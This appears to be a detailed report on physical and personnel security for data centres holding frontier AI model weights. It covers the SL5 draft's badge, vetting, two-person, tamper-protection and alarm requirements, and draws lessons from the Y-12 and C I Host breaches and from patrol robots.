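A genuine card used by its rightful holder may still carry permissions that the person should no longer have. People change jobs and contracts end, but the badge system may be separate from the personnel records, so their access may not be updated. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, recommends keeping a list of people approved to enter Top Secret areas without an escort, mainly because it saves staff from deciding each case at the door. But if staff rely on an outdated list, people who should have been removed from it can still enter unescorted. Permissions are safer if they expire unless the person in charge of the room renews them.

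The list of people allowed through each door is usually stored on an access-control server, which sends it to every door controller on the site. Someone who can edit the list can create a valid badge, and every later check will treat the intruder as an employee. An operator can limit the damage by giving the Red Zone a separate server, requiring two people to approve each new permission and comparing the list daily with a copy kept elsewhere. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve sensitive commands, particularly those involving weights or encryption keys, but let the operator decide whether granting a badge counts as sensitive.

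If the access-control server crashes, the doors may stay locked and stop work, or unlock and let anyone in. Door controllers that keep a recent copy of the list of permitted people can go on working for a while, but they may admit someone whose permission the operator has just withdrawn.

Emergency exits force a similar choice. Fire codes generally require that people can leave without a key, and many electric locks release when the power fails or a fire alarm sounds, which can unlock several doors at once. The operator can put a sensor on each exit, post guards outside during an evacuation and make everyone return through the vestibule. Some codes also allow an exit that sounds an alarm as soon as someone tries to leave and opens a few seconds later. The SL5 draft requires a vestibule at every exit but does not mention emergency doors, and interlocked doors are hard to reconcile with free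 escape.

A vestibule built for one person is too small for a full rack, so a data hall also has a loading route, with drivers, crates and doors that stay open for longer. A holding room with doors at both ends works as a vestibule for freight and gives staff time to unpack and inspect each delivery before it goes further. The SL5 draft calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing.

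Security weaknesses can go unfixed even after they are found. Between fiscal year 2023 and March 2025, assessments of Department of Veterans Affairs medical sites identified 3,609 vulnerabilities. GAO found that the department had not recorded whether it would act on more than 80% of the resulting recommendations, and had not tested whether its existing measures worked.

The draft lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify an SL5 facility, so the assessor would be even closer to the facility. The draft lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. The hospital tests are a reason to have outsiders test whether they can get through the doors.

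### People with legitimate access

People who are allowed inside can also do harm. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach AI companies, defines a human insider as "a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways". On this definition, the harm comes after the person is trusted, so no hiring check can rule it out.

Thiergart and colleagues sort staff into five sensitivity levels (SenL-1 to SenL-5) by their access to protected models and critical infrastructure. These levels are separate from RAND's security levels, which describe whole systems.

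| Level | Screening and monitoring | Added obligations | Entry to a Red Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure form; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Non-disclosure agreement; acknowledgement of monitoring | With an escort |
| SenL-3 | Same form; closer monitoring | Reports of foreign contacts; limits on second jobs | With an escort |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and referees | Notice of travel; acknowledgement of two-person approval rules | With an escort |
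| SenL-5 | Same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions after leaving | Without an escort, but never alone |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. It also screens again when someone moves to a more sensitive role or when monitoring raises a concern.

Vendors and anyone below SenL-5 must have a SenL-5 escort at all times in a Red Zone, and the operator must log all their activity. The GCSB similarly requires anyone unescorted in a Top Secret area to have a suitable clearance and briefing, and it describes recording escorted access as standard practice.

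Almost anyone can see that a visitor has opened the wrong cabinet, but an escort needs technical knowledge to notice that the visitor has fitted the wrong part. The log may not help much either, because it may depend on the escort's own account. The draft bans cameras and microphones in Red Zones as "collaborative computing devices" and states no exemption for security cameras.

The escort rule could also be very demanding. A researcher at any terminal on the protected network is in a Red Zone, so they must hold SenL-5 or have an escort all day. The draft describes SenL-5 as a level for custodians of the weights, which suggests a small group. A company with hundreds of researchers on the network would have to enlarge its most trusted group or employ a great many escorts. Enlarging the group is probably cheaper, but it would let more people enter without an escort.

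### What a private employer cannot check

The disclosure form at every level is a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's security clearance questionnaire. A company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. The drafters call private vetting inherently limited, and their first open question is whether it can be adequate for SL5 without government help.

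A company cannot obtain security clearances for its staff on its own. An applicant needs a sponsoring federal agency and duties that require access to classified information, according to RAND's work on US government vetting. Model weights are a commercial secret, so handling them does not by itself qualify anyone.

State law adds another obstacle. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* discusses California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which matters because most leading AI developers are headquartered there. An employer that commissions an investigative report from an outside firm must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a company should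 not show candidates their counterintelligence assessments. The SL5 standard's drafters also list California and Illinois privacy laws as possible barriers to monitoring staff after hiring.

Excluding foreign staff would be simpler but would shut out much of the available talent. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It argues for judging individuals by their contacts and conduct, such as regular travel to certain countries or continuing business ties there, with the most rigorous checks for the few who could move raw weights. This is fairer than judging by nationality, but it depends on records that may be abroad and beyond a private employer's reach. The SL5 draft still leaves open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

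A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting personnel. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access. That would avoid showing the assessment to the employee, but it would also make mistakes harder for the employee to correct, and disclosure laws exist partly to allow such corrections.

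Nuclear operators have a firmer legal basis. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2022) sets specific requirements for authorising access to nuclear power plants and for checking the criminal history of anyone who enters without an escort. Operators of other critical systems have written their own rules. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) publicly sets out trusted roles, background checks and contractor requirements for the people who look after the master signing key of the internet's domain name system. An AI company could publish a similar policy without revealing how its doors are secured.

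Even with better records, an employee could become a threat after being hired. According to the NIST control on insider threats, which the SL5 draft adopts, disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some types of insider crime. Managers may see these signs long before the next screening if the human resources and security departments talk to each other. However, an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service may show none of them.

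### Two-person integrity

The SL5 draft partly makes up for weak vetting by requiring two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone at all times. This is stricter than the usual control on a cage or safe. Secure Controls Framework's *Dual Authorization for Physical Access* (2026) describes a rule under which two authorised people need separate cards, keys or PINs to get in. One of them could then leave the other alone with the machines without breaking that rule.

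A two-person rule is harder to enforce than a limit on who may enter, because a vestibule admits one person at a time and the first to arrive is briefly alone inside unless the designers add a second holding area. Keeping two people in a room around the clock also requires 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees before allowing for leave. Read literally, the rule requires two SenL-5 employees to be present during a vendor's visit, because the vendor does not count as an authorised person.

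The two-person rule fails if both people collude. NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the people who share two-person duties, but rotation gives only limited protection. If two of 20 custodians work for the same adversary and one randomly chosen pair is on duty each day, the chance that the two work together on a given day is one in 190. Over 250 working days, the chance that this happens at least once is about 73%. With permanent pairs assigned at random, the chance that they are partners is only about 5%, but they would then be together on every shift.

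Rotating partners is more useful against a lone insider who hopes to recruit a colleague than against two people who are already colluding, because it keeps the insider from working with the same person for months. It also makes it hard to predict when any two people will work together. To keep colluders apart, the operator would have to draw the two members of each pair from separate groups, such as different departments, and even that could fail if the adversary had recruited in both.

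The rule can also fail when honest people defer to someone more senior or expert. A junior technician may not question an engineer's explanation for opening another cabinet, and a guard may not understand it. The SL5 draft's related rule on two-person approval for operations on the weights creates some risk of this because only one of the two people has to hold SenL-5, and the other may be a subordinate with strong reasons to agree.

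The hospital tests provide a crude measure of how often bystanders step in. In 25 of 26 tests, nobody confronted an investigator who appeared to be drinking vodka in a waiting room, and in eight tests GAO recorded police or security guards nearby who did not notice or act. The results show that the mere presence of other people can achieve little, although a waiting room is a poor model of a data hall, where the second person has been told to watch.

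A second person is more likely to intervene if they have their own copy of the work order, enough training to follow the task and clear authority to stop it. For digital operations, the operator can also split a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. The second person could still approve an action without thinking about it.

### Tamper-evident enclosures

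Once somebody has opened the cabinet, the remaining protection is on the machine itself. A tamper-evident enclosure is a case or seal that shows lasting signs if someone opens it. A tamper-responsive enclosure uses sensors to detect tampering and reacts, for instance by erasing the encryption keys before the intruder can reach them.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider tamper evidence and tamper response for AI accelerators. They want AI developers to be able to prove how they use their chips, including to other countries under a treaty, so the attacker may be the chips' owner. They think tamper evidence is enough for checking past use, because it would expose tampering with a large number of devices. Guarantees about future use need a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator.

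Checking seals at random works better against widespread tampering than against a thief or saboteur, who may need to open only a few machines. Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators and inspectors examine 500 at random. If somebody has tampered with 1% of the accelerators, the inspectors have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one of those. If somebody has tampered with a single device, the chance is 0.5%. Against a thief or saboteur, it makes more sense to inspect every machine in a cabinet after each recorded opening.

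Seals do not slow an intruder who is willing to leave traces, and finding a broken seal does not recover stolen weights. Seals also cannot detect misuse through an ordinary port or a maintenance login, because neither requires opening the case. Technicians break seals for legitimate repairs, so the operator has to record each seal's number and control the supply of replacements.

A tamper-responsive enclosure can protect the keys without waiting for an inspection, but its false alarms do more damage. If one device in 10,000 triggered falsely each year and the response permanently disabled the accelerator, the same site would lose ten accelerators a year. A saboteur might also trigger the response deliberately. Erasing only the keys would do less damage if the operator could restore them safely.

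Thiergart and colleagues require tamper protection for the accelerators with direct access to the weights. The protection must cover the computing cores and memory, where data has to be unencrypted during calculation. They let the operator choose the mechanism and note that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks.

The technology for accelerators is still at an early stage. Petrie and Aarne set demanding design goals, including compatibility with existing cooling, few false alarms and, in typical cases, an added cost of roughly 1% to 2%. They estimate that building the protection into the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when they published, the new chips would displace the older ones between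 late 2028 and early 2033.

The SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. Enclosures fitted to existing accelerators could arrive sooner, but Petrie and Aarne warn that added hardware may be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip and may need extra protection in the supply chain. One of the SL5 drafters' open questions is whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

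## Alarms, cameras and human guards

Fence cables, door switches and cabinet tamper sensors can detect an intruder but not stop one. They send a signal to a control room, where an operator decides what caused it and whether to send someone. The public evidence on how well people do this comes mainly from a US nuclear weapons site, a robbed commercial data centre and the burglar-alarm trade.

### From the sensor to the guard

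Gordon and Wyss count an intrusion as detected only if the sensor works, the signal reaches the alarm station and someone assesses the alarm correctly. If these are independent, the chance of detection is the product of all three:

$$P_D = P_{\text{sensor}} \times P_{\text{signal}} \times P_{\text{assessment}}$$

Suppose a sensor registers 95% of intruders and its signal gets through 97% of the time. The chance of detection is 92% if the operator never makes a mistake, but 46% if the operator dismisses half of the real alarms. In the second case, an analyst who calculates the probability of interruption from the sensor's 95% alone would rate the site far too highly.

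| Link | How it can fail | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Weather or animals set it off, or an intruder takes a route it does not cover | Overlapping sensors of different kinds; regular tests with real people |
| Signal | A cable, radio link or power supply fails, or someone interferes with it | Two independent links; treating silence as an alarm |
| Camera check | The camera is broken, in darkness or pointing elsewhere | A fixed camera for each sensor zone; recordings from just before the alarm |
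| Operator's decision | The operator expects a harmless cause or has too many alarms to check | Fewer nuisance alarms; staged intrusions |
| Dispatch | The message is late, vague or reaches only one guard | A recorded radio channel that every guard can hear |
| Arrival | The guards are too far away, too few or unprepared | Posts close to the target; realistic exercises |

Every type of sensor has blind spots. A switch on a door does not detect a hole in the wall beside it, and a vibration sensor is of little use next to a busy road. Anderson's *Physical Protection* (2008), a textbook chapter that is old but still useful on alarms, describes a more general dilemma. Sensors close to the target produce few false alarms because their environment is controlled. Guards need an alarm from the fence to have enough time to respond, but wind, wildlife and traffic can trigger false alarms there.

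High-security sites traditionally reduce false alarms by using several rings of fencing. An outer fence keeps out animals and drunk people, so they set off the sensors between it and an inner fence less often. This needs land, which a data centre on one floor of a city building doesn't have.

Anderson thinks a sophisticated attacker is at least as likely to attack an alarm's communications as its sensors. When he wrote, London insurers required two independent alarm links at any premises insured for more than £20 million. The chips in a large AI data hall are probably worth far more than that. The operator also needs a rule for what guards do when a link fails. If they find nothing wrong and leave the link down until morning, an intruder has the rest of the night to break in.

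### Why almost every alarm is false

If a site has 200 sensors and each produces one nuisance alarm a day, the control room will receive 365,000 nuisance alarms over five years. If one real intruder also sets off a sensor in that time, an operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 99.999% of the time but would miss the intruder.

Nuisance alarms come in clusters, so they can overwhelm an operator even if the average workload looks manageable. On average, the alarms arrive about seven minutes apart, and at a minute each they take up less than three and a half hours a day. But if a storm sets off every sensor once every ten minutes, the operator gets 20 alarms a minute and can't check them properly, and an intruder can choose to come during the storm.

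Anderson reports that radar operators perform worse once more than about 15% of their alarms are false, and that most people who respond to intruder alarms face a much higher false alarm rate. After three to five false alarms from the same site in a year, many police forces stop responding until the alarm company or a keyholder has checked the site. A site that relies on the police could therefore lose their prompt response if its sensors are bad.

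An intruder can also cause false alarms on purpose until the guards stop coming. The remedy is to post someone wherever unexplained alarms keep recurring, although tired guards are likely to ignore those alarms instead.

Requiring two sensors to trigger together greatly reduces the number of alarms. Suppose the 200 sensors form 100 pairs, each covering one stretch of ground, and the system alerts the operator only when both sensors in a pair trigger within two minutes of each other. If nuisance alarms are independent, the operator will receive about 500 in five years instead of 365,000. However, the system will also miss more intruders. If each sensor independently detects 90% of intruders, accepting an alarm from either sensor catches 99%, while requiring both catches only 81%. The reduction in alarms is also smaller during a storm, which shakes the fence and moves the bushes at the same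 time.

Software that filters alarms involves a similar trade-off. If it removes 99% of the nuisance alarms in the example, 3,650 remain, or about two a day, and the operator can examine each one carefully. But if the software keeps only 90% of real alarms, it has a one in ten chance of discarding the alarm from the site's only real intrusion before anyone sees it.

The filter's value depends on how well the operator performed without it. Suppose an operator recognises a real intruder half the time when handling 200 alarms a day, and 95% of the time when handling two. The filter then raises the overall chance of recognising an intruder from 50% to about 86%. An operator who already recognised 90% of intruders would do slightly worse with it. A safer design ranks the alarms with the most suspicious first and deletes none, though an operator with a long queue may never reach the bottom.

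### Software that watches the cameras

The simplest video software compares successive images and raises an alarm when enough of the picture changes, so a moving branch or a car's headlights can set it off. Newer software uses a neural network trained on labelled pictures to find people, follows each person from one image to the next and applies a rule, such as raising an alarm when someone crosses a line. It can ignore most branches and foxes, but it is likely to be less reliable at detecting people who look unlike those in its training pictures because they are far away, partly hidden or in fog. The same applies to a patrol robot's camera, whose alarms join the same queue as those from other cameras.

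An accuracy score is a poor guide to how person-detection software will perform at a site. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 864,000 a day. If all of them are empty, software that classifies 99.9% of empty images correctly will still report a person in 864. These errors tend to come in bursts, so there will be fewer alarms than errors, but the score doesn't show how many fewer. A buyer needs to know the number of false alarms per camera per day in every season, and the share of staged intruders that the software detected at the same settings.

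Showing 99% detection with 95% confidence takes 299 tests without a miss, about ten times as many as showing 90%. Few operators would stage that many intrusions in front of one camera, let alone repeat them in rain and at night, so a claim of 99% for a particular camera is almost certainly based on tests done elsewhere.

Researchers have also designed printed patterns for clothing that make some person detectors miss the wearer. These patterns exploit the quirks of particular software, so one designed for one detector may not work on another. They also tend to work less well on a moving person than in a digital image, because cloth folds, the light changes, and the pattern's distance and angle from the camera vary. The wearer has to stay undetected while crossing the camera's whole field of view. The pattern doesn't affect a vibration sensor on the fence, and a human operator watching the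 video would still see the person.

The danger is greatest where the software can cancel alarms before anyone looks at the picture. An operator can reduce it by not letting person-detection software cancel alarms from other types of sensor, and by having someone review a sample of the alarms the software discards. At the illustrative site, reviewing one discarded alarm in 100 would add about two checks a day. These checks would probably reveal a camera that had stopped recognising people in the rain, but they would have only a 1% chance of catching the single real intrusion.

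### How quickly guards must respond

Thiergart and colleagues take their alarm rules for Red Zones from the US intelligence community. Sensors must cover every entry point on the perimeter, and motion detectors must cover the space inside. The response time is five minutes for open storage, where secret material is accessible outside containers, and 15 minutes for closed storage, where staff lock it in government-approved containers before leaving the room unoccupied.

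The draft does not say which category a rack of running servers falls into. Operators cannot lock a working AI cluster in a safe, so five minutes seems the natural reading. The draft requires shielded enclosures for racks that process protected models, but they are meant to contain electromagnetic signals.

Five minutes may still be too slow to stop sabotage. In Sandia's reactor exercise, a response force that took five minutes would arrive in time only if the sensor at the outer wall, which had a 1% chance of detecting an intrusion, had raised the alarm. The intelligence community wrote its five-minute rule for rooms that hold secrets, where a thief usually has to find the material and escape with it.

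Other rules in the draft could slow the guards down. The escort rule requires guards to hold SenL-5 or wait for someone who does. The draft's ban on cameras in Red Zones, if read literally, also prevents an operator from checking a motion alarm remotely, so someone would have to go in to find out whether the alarm was real.

According to Anderson, international regulations required sites with more than 500 grams of plutonium to keep the alarm control centre and the response force on the premises. An AI company that wanted to meet a five-minute limit reliably would probably have to do the same.

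### The intrusion at Y-12

Y-12 is a US government complex in Tennessee that processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. In 2012 it planned to spend about $150 million on security. Early on 28 July that year, three protesters cut through three fences and reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. Priest (2012) reported in the *Washington Post* that they were an 82-year-old nun, an elderly gardener and a house painter. They splattered blood on the walls and held up protest signs.

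The sensors worked during the Y-12 breach, and the guards knew immediately that several alarms had gone off, according to the Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). The Inspector General, who audits the DOE, found that almost every later step in the response failed.

A fixed camera covering the point of entry had been out of service for about six months. An officer inside the building used a movable camera instead, although the rules allowed only cameras locked in position for this purpose, partly because an intruder can watch a moving camera and avoid it. The movable camera did show the protesters cutting through the barriers, but the officer failed to notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside. When the protesters hammered on the wall, officers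 took them for maintenance workers, who they said often turned up unannounced in the dark. (Plant officials confirmed that people did such work early in the morning, but said there was a process for approving it.)

The guard force was slow to send an officer. It dispatched its first two responders by cell phone, although the site's rules required a radio system that other guards could hear and that recorded the calls. The first officer to arrive stayed in his vehicle to take a call from a supervisor. He told investigators that he noticed the protesters only when they walked up to surrender. He did not draw his weapon or secure the area, and he let them take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived and took control.

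The contractor fired this officer. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that he was the one guard who had apprehended the intruders. His conduct, as the Inspector General describes it, is hard to defend, but the same account shows that managers had weakened the system long before he got the call.

Y-12 had classed its cameras as "security significant" instead of "critical", so repairs could wait. The department required work on critical equipment to start within 24 hours, and another site in the same nuclear weapons complex treated its cameras as critical. According to the American Institute of Physics, it emerged at a congressional hearing that one camera only had to be switched back on and another was fixed in 24 hours.

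Another security feature, which the Inspector General did not name, had stopped working, and nobody knew when. Staff had tested the equipment only by checking that it sent a signal. At least one officer thought the feature would have revealed the protesters before they cut the innermost fence.

Managers made up for broken equipment by sending guards to check every alarm. This was meant to be temporary, but it could become permanent because officials accepted it as a reason not to press for repairs. Guards started their shifts without knowing which equipment was broken. The security contractor had also ended nightly patrols inside the site and reduced roving patrols to save money. Officials in Washington justified the budget cuts partly by pointing to new and better technology.

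None of this had shown up in the site's ratings, because federal officials based them on the contractors' assessments of themselves. An independent review in May 2012, which covered only the alarm system, concluded that it was highly likely to detect intruders. That may have been correct, since the alarms did go off two months later. Priest reported that classified investigations in 2010 had already found broken cameras, sloppy maintenance and poorly trained guards.

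The number of false alarms at Y-12 is less certain. An interviewee in The Daily Beast described a culture of tolerating more than 1,000 a day. Schneier's *Human and Technology Failures in Nuclear Facilities* quotes the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who wrote that wildlife set off the motion detectors so often that guards assumed every alarm was false. The Inspector General gives no count, but reports that a senior security official thought false alarms and the overuse of stopgap measures might have made the guards complacent.

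The record only partly supports Gusterson, who blamed the American preference for automating security. Much of the technology was broken, but a working camera showed the intruders to a trained officer who failed to see them. Hiring more officers with the same expectations might not have helped much.

Within a day of the break-in, Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical, but one of the repaired cameras failed again within days. According to Oak Ridge Today, the site later reported significantly fewer false and nuisance alarms and two successful force-on-force exercises. A later Inspector General's report, quoted in POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, found that the site had spent more than $50 million on upgrades without developing the required overall method for managing and integrating its security systems.

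### The robberies at C I Host

C I Host, a budget hosting company, rented part of the third floor of an eight-storey building in Chicago to house other companies' servers. It advertised round-the-clock cameras, card readers, biometric locks and double-locking mantraps. Intruders still broke in at least four times between August 2005 and October 2007, according to police records and former customers cited in *Masked thieves storm into Chicago colocation (again!)* (Goodin, 2007).

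*Insecure Servers* (Miner, 2007) describes a series of break-ins and robberies at one company. In September 2005 someone cut a hole through a wall. A year later an intruder held a gun to an employee's head, then blindfolded and bound the employee. The company's lawyer complained that it was an exaggeration to speak of four robberies, since two of the incidents were only break-ins.

Accounts of the fourth incident, on 2 October 2007, conflict. The company told customers that at least two masked intruders had cut through a reinforced wall with a power saw, then repeatedly shocked the night manager with a Taser and beaten him. Police said that no guards were present and that the intruders attacked an employee who had responded to the burglar alarm.

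Three months after the robbery, the chief executive, Christopher Faulkner, gave a different version in ITBusiness.ca's *Data centre robbery a warning of what lies ahead*. He said the robbers climbed a fire escape, found the hired guard away from his post and waited in a hall for the only employee on duty to come out. They then used the employee's badge and PIN and forced him to scan his finger. Faulkner said the wall-cutting happened in 2005 and might have taken seven hours.

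The losses are also uncertain. Police counted at least 20 stolen servers, and Faulkner estimated that the equipment would cost between $50,000 and $100,000 new. But in both accounts of the robbery, one employee faced the intruders without a guard.

If the police account is right, the alarm worked, but the person it summoned became the robbers' victim. If Faulkner's is right, the badge, PIN and fingerprint all failed because the robbers could coerce the one person who held all three. Another factor would have helped only if it required approval from somebody outside the robbers' reach. Dual controls protect staff as well as assets, because a robber gains less by threatening an employee who cannot open the door alone. Anderson says staff accept these controls more readily when they understand this.

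C I Host replaced the outside security firm with an armed guard on its own payroll and trained its staff to cooperate fully with intruders. This is sensible for technicians, but it means someone else has to respond to a break-in. Faulkner was not sure that an armed guard could have stopped the robbery. When Miner visited with a customer, a guard checked the customer's identification but not Miner's, let both into the server room and went back to his office.

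This case involved one cheap, shared facility nearly 20 years ago, so it is weak evidence of how often thieves enter modern AI sites. The head of a data centre managers' association said at the time that he did not expect such robberies to become a trend. Thieves want the equipment, but they may prefer to steal it from lorries. The cargo-theft analysts Verisk CargoNet told Fortune (2026) that AI servers and chips are an increasingly attractive target and that growing demand exposes more of them to theft in transit.

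### What human guards add

Guards can use judgement in situations an alarm system wasn't programmed to handle. They can question a visitor, notice that an explanation makes no sense or decide that several small oddities together deserve attention. But they can also be fooled. In December 2007, thieves dressed as police officers talked their way into a Verizon data centre in London, tied up the guards and took more than $4 million worth of equipment, according to press reports collected in Data Center Knowledge's *'Ocean's 11' Data Center Robbery in London* (2007). Before opening the door to people who appear to be police, a guard should confirm who they are by calling the police on a number the site already has.

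Unlike cameras, guards can also use force, but an operator has to decide in advance how much. An armed guard in a data hall brings a weapon that an intruder could take. The DOE Office of Inspector General criticised the first officer to respond at Y-12 for leaving his gun where the protesters might have seized it.

Private guards can usually ask people to leave, but their legal powers to search and detain vary by place and are generally narrower than those of the police. Even at Y-12, federal agents made the arrests. An AI company therefore needs an agreement with the local police about who will come, how quickly, and who will be in charge when they arrive.

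Habituation weakens all of these measures, and it is a reasonable response to experience. A guard who has answered 500 alarms at the same fence and found a deer each time will expect a deer the next time, and will walk more slowly and look less carefully. Telling guards to stay alert does little to change that expectation, but giving them real things to find can change it.

Airports offer some evidence that frequent testing helps screeners detect threats. Anderson describes X-ray machines that occasionally insert a picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a bag, and testers who hide real objects in luggage. In results reported in 2006, screeners missed 75% of the test threats in Los Angeles and 60% at Chicago O'Hare, where tests took place once per shift. Screeners in San Francisco, where they were tested several times per shift, missed 20%. They also worked for a private company, so the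 difference may not be entirely due to the extra tests.

Staged intrusions work much better once there are fewer nuisance alarms. At the illustrative site with 200 alarms a day, one test a day would make up only 0.5% of what the operator sees. After the software removed 99% of the nuisance alarms, the same daily test would make up a third, so the operator would have good reason to expect a person on the screen.

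Tests are useful only if the guards don't know what is coming. The Y-12 guard force had a long history of problems with testing and training. In 2012, the DOE Office of Inspector General listed earlier inspections, which had found that two members of the force saw computer simulations of a performance test beforehand and that officers signed attendance sheets for training they never received. According to a later review by the same office, a few weeks after the break-in an inspector assessing the guards found the next day's knowledge test in his escort's patrol vehicle. Officials had to suspend the testing and rewrite the questions.

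## Robots and drones on patrol

The security contractor at Y-12 ended its nightly patrols inside the site to save money. Robot makers now offer data centres a cheaper way to run such patrols, with machines that walk or fly the same route every night. Most of the evidence on how well these machines work comes from the makers and their customers. The research on where to send patrols is stronger, and it applies to both guards and robots.

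### What a patrol robot does

At the Utah campus of Novva, a data-centre company, staff teach a four-legged robot called Spot its route by manually guiding it through the building, according to Swinhoe's *Who's a good bot?*. Printed codes around the building help its cameras confirm its position. Spot then runs preset missions, in which it measures temperatures, reads equipment displays and compares people's faces with a list of expected visitors. It sends the results to a control centre, along with a photograph and the location of anyone it does not recognise, then walks back to its dock to recharge.

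The readings are useful only when compared with a baseline. Air that is normal behind a row of servers might indicate a fault in a corridor, so Novva's staff look for statistical anomalies. *Perimeter Security Inspection*, from Spot's maker, Boston Dynamics, describes software that compares images with a baseline to find changes such as a propped door or a damaged fence. If the door was already propped open when the operator recorded the baseline, the software may treat that as normal.

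The patrol robots that vendors call autonomous are autonomous mostly in how they move. Software also does some of the recognition, and people decide how to respond.

| Product | Movement | Judgement | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, as Novva uses it | Runs preset missions and returns to its dock | Software flags strangers and anomalies; the control centre follows up | None; staff would call the police |
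| Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 | Follows fence lines and recharges itself | Software flags people and vehicles; security staff decide what to do | None in its published data-centre role |
| Asylon's DroneDog and drones | Follow planned patrols; remote staff can take control | Software flags events; Asylon's staff verify them | None in the published service; staff alert guards or police |

Software is increasingly used to assess what patrol robots detect. Boston Dynamics' *Media Coverage* describes updates from 2025 that use a Google DeepMind model to analyse hazards as well as detect them. Novva's *Robotic Dogs Trained with Gen AI* describes robots that use OpenAI's models to look for threats to equipment and for vehicles without licence plates. These systems send alerts to staff.

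Remote operators can use a robot to tell people to leave, even if it cannot use force. *Už i pracovníky ostrahy nahrazují roboti. V Atlantě hlídkují robotičtí psi*, a Czech article from iDNES.cz based on Reuters reporting, describes two robot dogs at an apartment complex in Atlanta. Their operators steer them, speak through their loudspeakers and can call the police if people refuse to go. The complex's manager said that human guards had been afraid to approach groups in the car park. Remote operators have no such fear, but their warnings have little effect if nobody comes to enforce them.

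The robots' supplier, Undaunted, claims burglaries at the complex stopped and car thefts fell by 75%, but the article gives no comparison with similar complexes. Some of the effect may come from novelty. In Boston Dynamics' webinar with Asylon and one of its customers, *Leveraging Robotics for Smarter Perimeter Security Inspections*, a salesman argues that intruders stop because they don't know what the robot can do. But people learn what to expect from the robots. One Atlanta resident said they reminded him of video-game characters at first and now seem like friendly helpers.

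### Where robots are working

Novva has used Spot robots since 2021. DCD's *Novva Data Centers to deploy customized Boston Dynamics robot in Utah* reported that Brigham Young University had customised them to monitor the site. Novva's chief executive, Wes Swenson, told Swinhoe that he expected to have 16 to 20 in Utah eventually, but Novva's later account still mentions two. The company also flies drones around the perimeter. If fence sensors detect a vibration that the wind does not seem to explain, a drone launches automatically to film the location.

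Ghost Robotics told Business Insider that its Vision 60 robot dog was at a "handful" of data centres, mainly guarding the outer perimeter (Jacobs, *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*). That is a very small share of the roughly 5,000 data centres in the United States. Boston Dynamics told the same outlet about a "huge, huge uptick in interest" but did not say how many of its robots were at work.

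Asylon builds its DroneDog by adding cameras, a computer and a weatherproof dock to Spot, and sells it as a service that includes remote staff. Asylon's *Data Centers* advertises fence patrols, night cover and alarm checks but names no data-centre customer. The company is growing. It counts more than 300,000 automated missions across its sites, and *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a large new contract.

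The number of missions is a poor measure of security because most missions find nothing. In the webinar, Asylon's chief executive counted over 1,000 security or safety events in more than 100,000 ground missions, or roughly one for every 100 patrols. Some were useful finds. At a Maui farm owned by the crop-science company Bayer, a DroneDog's thermal camera detected a brush fire most of a mile away around midnight, and another patrol found feral pigs heading for valuable seed crops. But an operator who watches 99 quiet patrols for each event may get as used to finding nothing as a guard on foot.

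The robots also break down. Asylon's Brent McLaughlin told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that "tech fails" and needs constant maintenance, although several of the company's robots had walked more than 10,000 miles. Bayer had previously tried wheeled robots from other suppliers and found them unreliable. Asylon typically promises to limit downtime to 72 hours, so a site with no guards to spare could go up to three nights without a patrol.

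Novva's robots work inside data halls, but the SL5 draft standard's bans on wireless devices, cameras and microphones would probably keep them out of a Red Zone. At an SL5 site, robots would therefore be most useful outdoors, around the fence, generators and transformers. If another company monitors the robots remotely, its staff will see the site's video, so the site's operator would need to vet them or run the control room itself.

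### Robots at the Nevada nuclear test site

The US government was using patrol robots at a sensitive site well before the AI boom. On 30 September 2010, the Nevada National Security Site, a former nuclear testing ground, began operating the first of three robots called MDARS, short for Mobile Detection Assessment Response System. In *Robots become nuclear site's junkyard dogs*, Beidel describes one robot watching over 25 acres of underground pits that held classified material.

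The MDARS robot carried radar, cameras and audio equipment. It could travel at up to 20 miles per hour and run for more than half a day without refuelling, according to the Department of Energy's *Robot on Security Patrol* (2010). It tracked gates and locks with radio tags. It had no weapons, and the department denied a website's claim that the robot carried live missiles.

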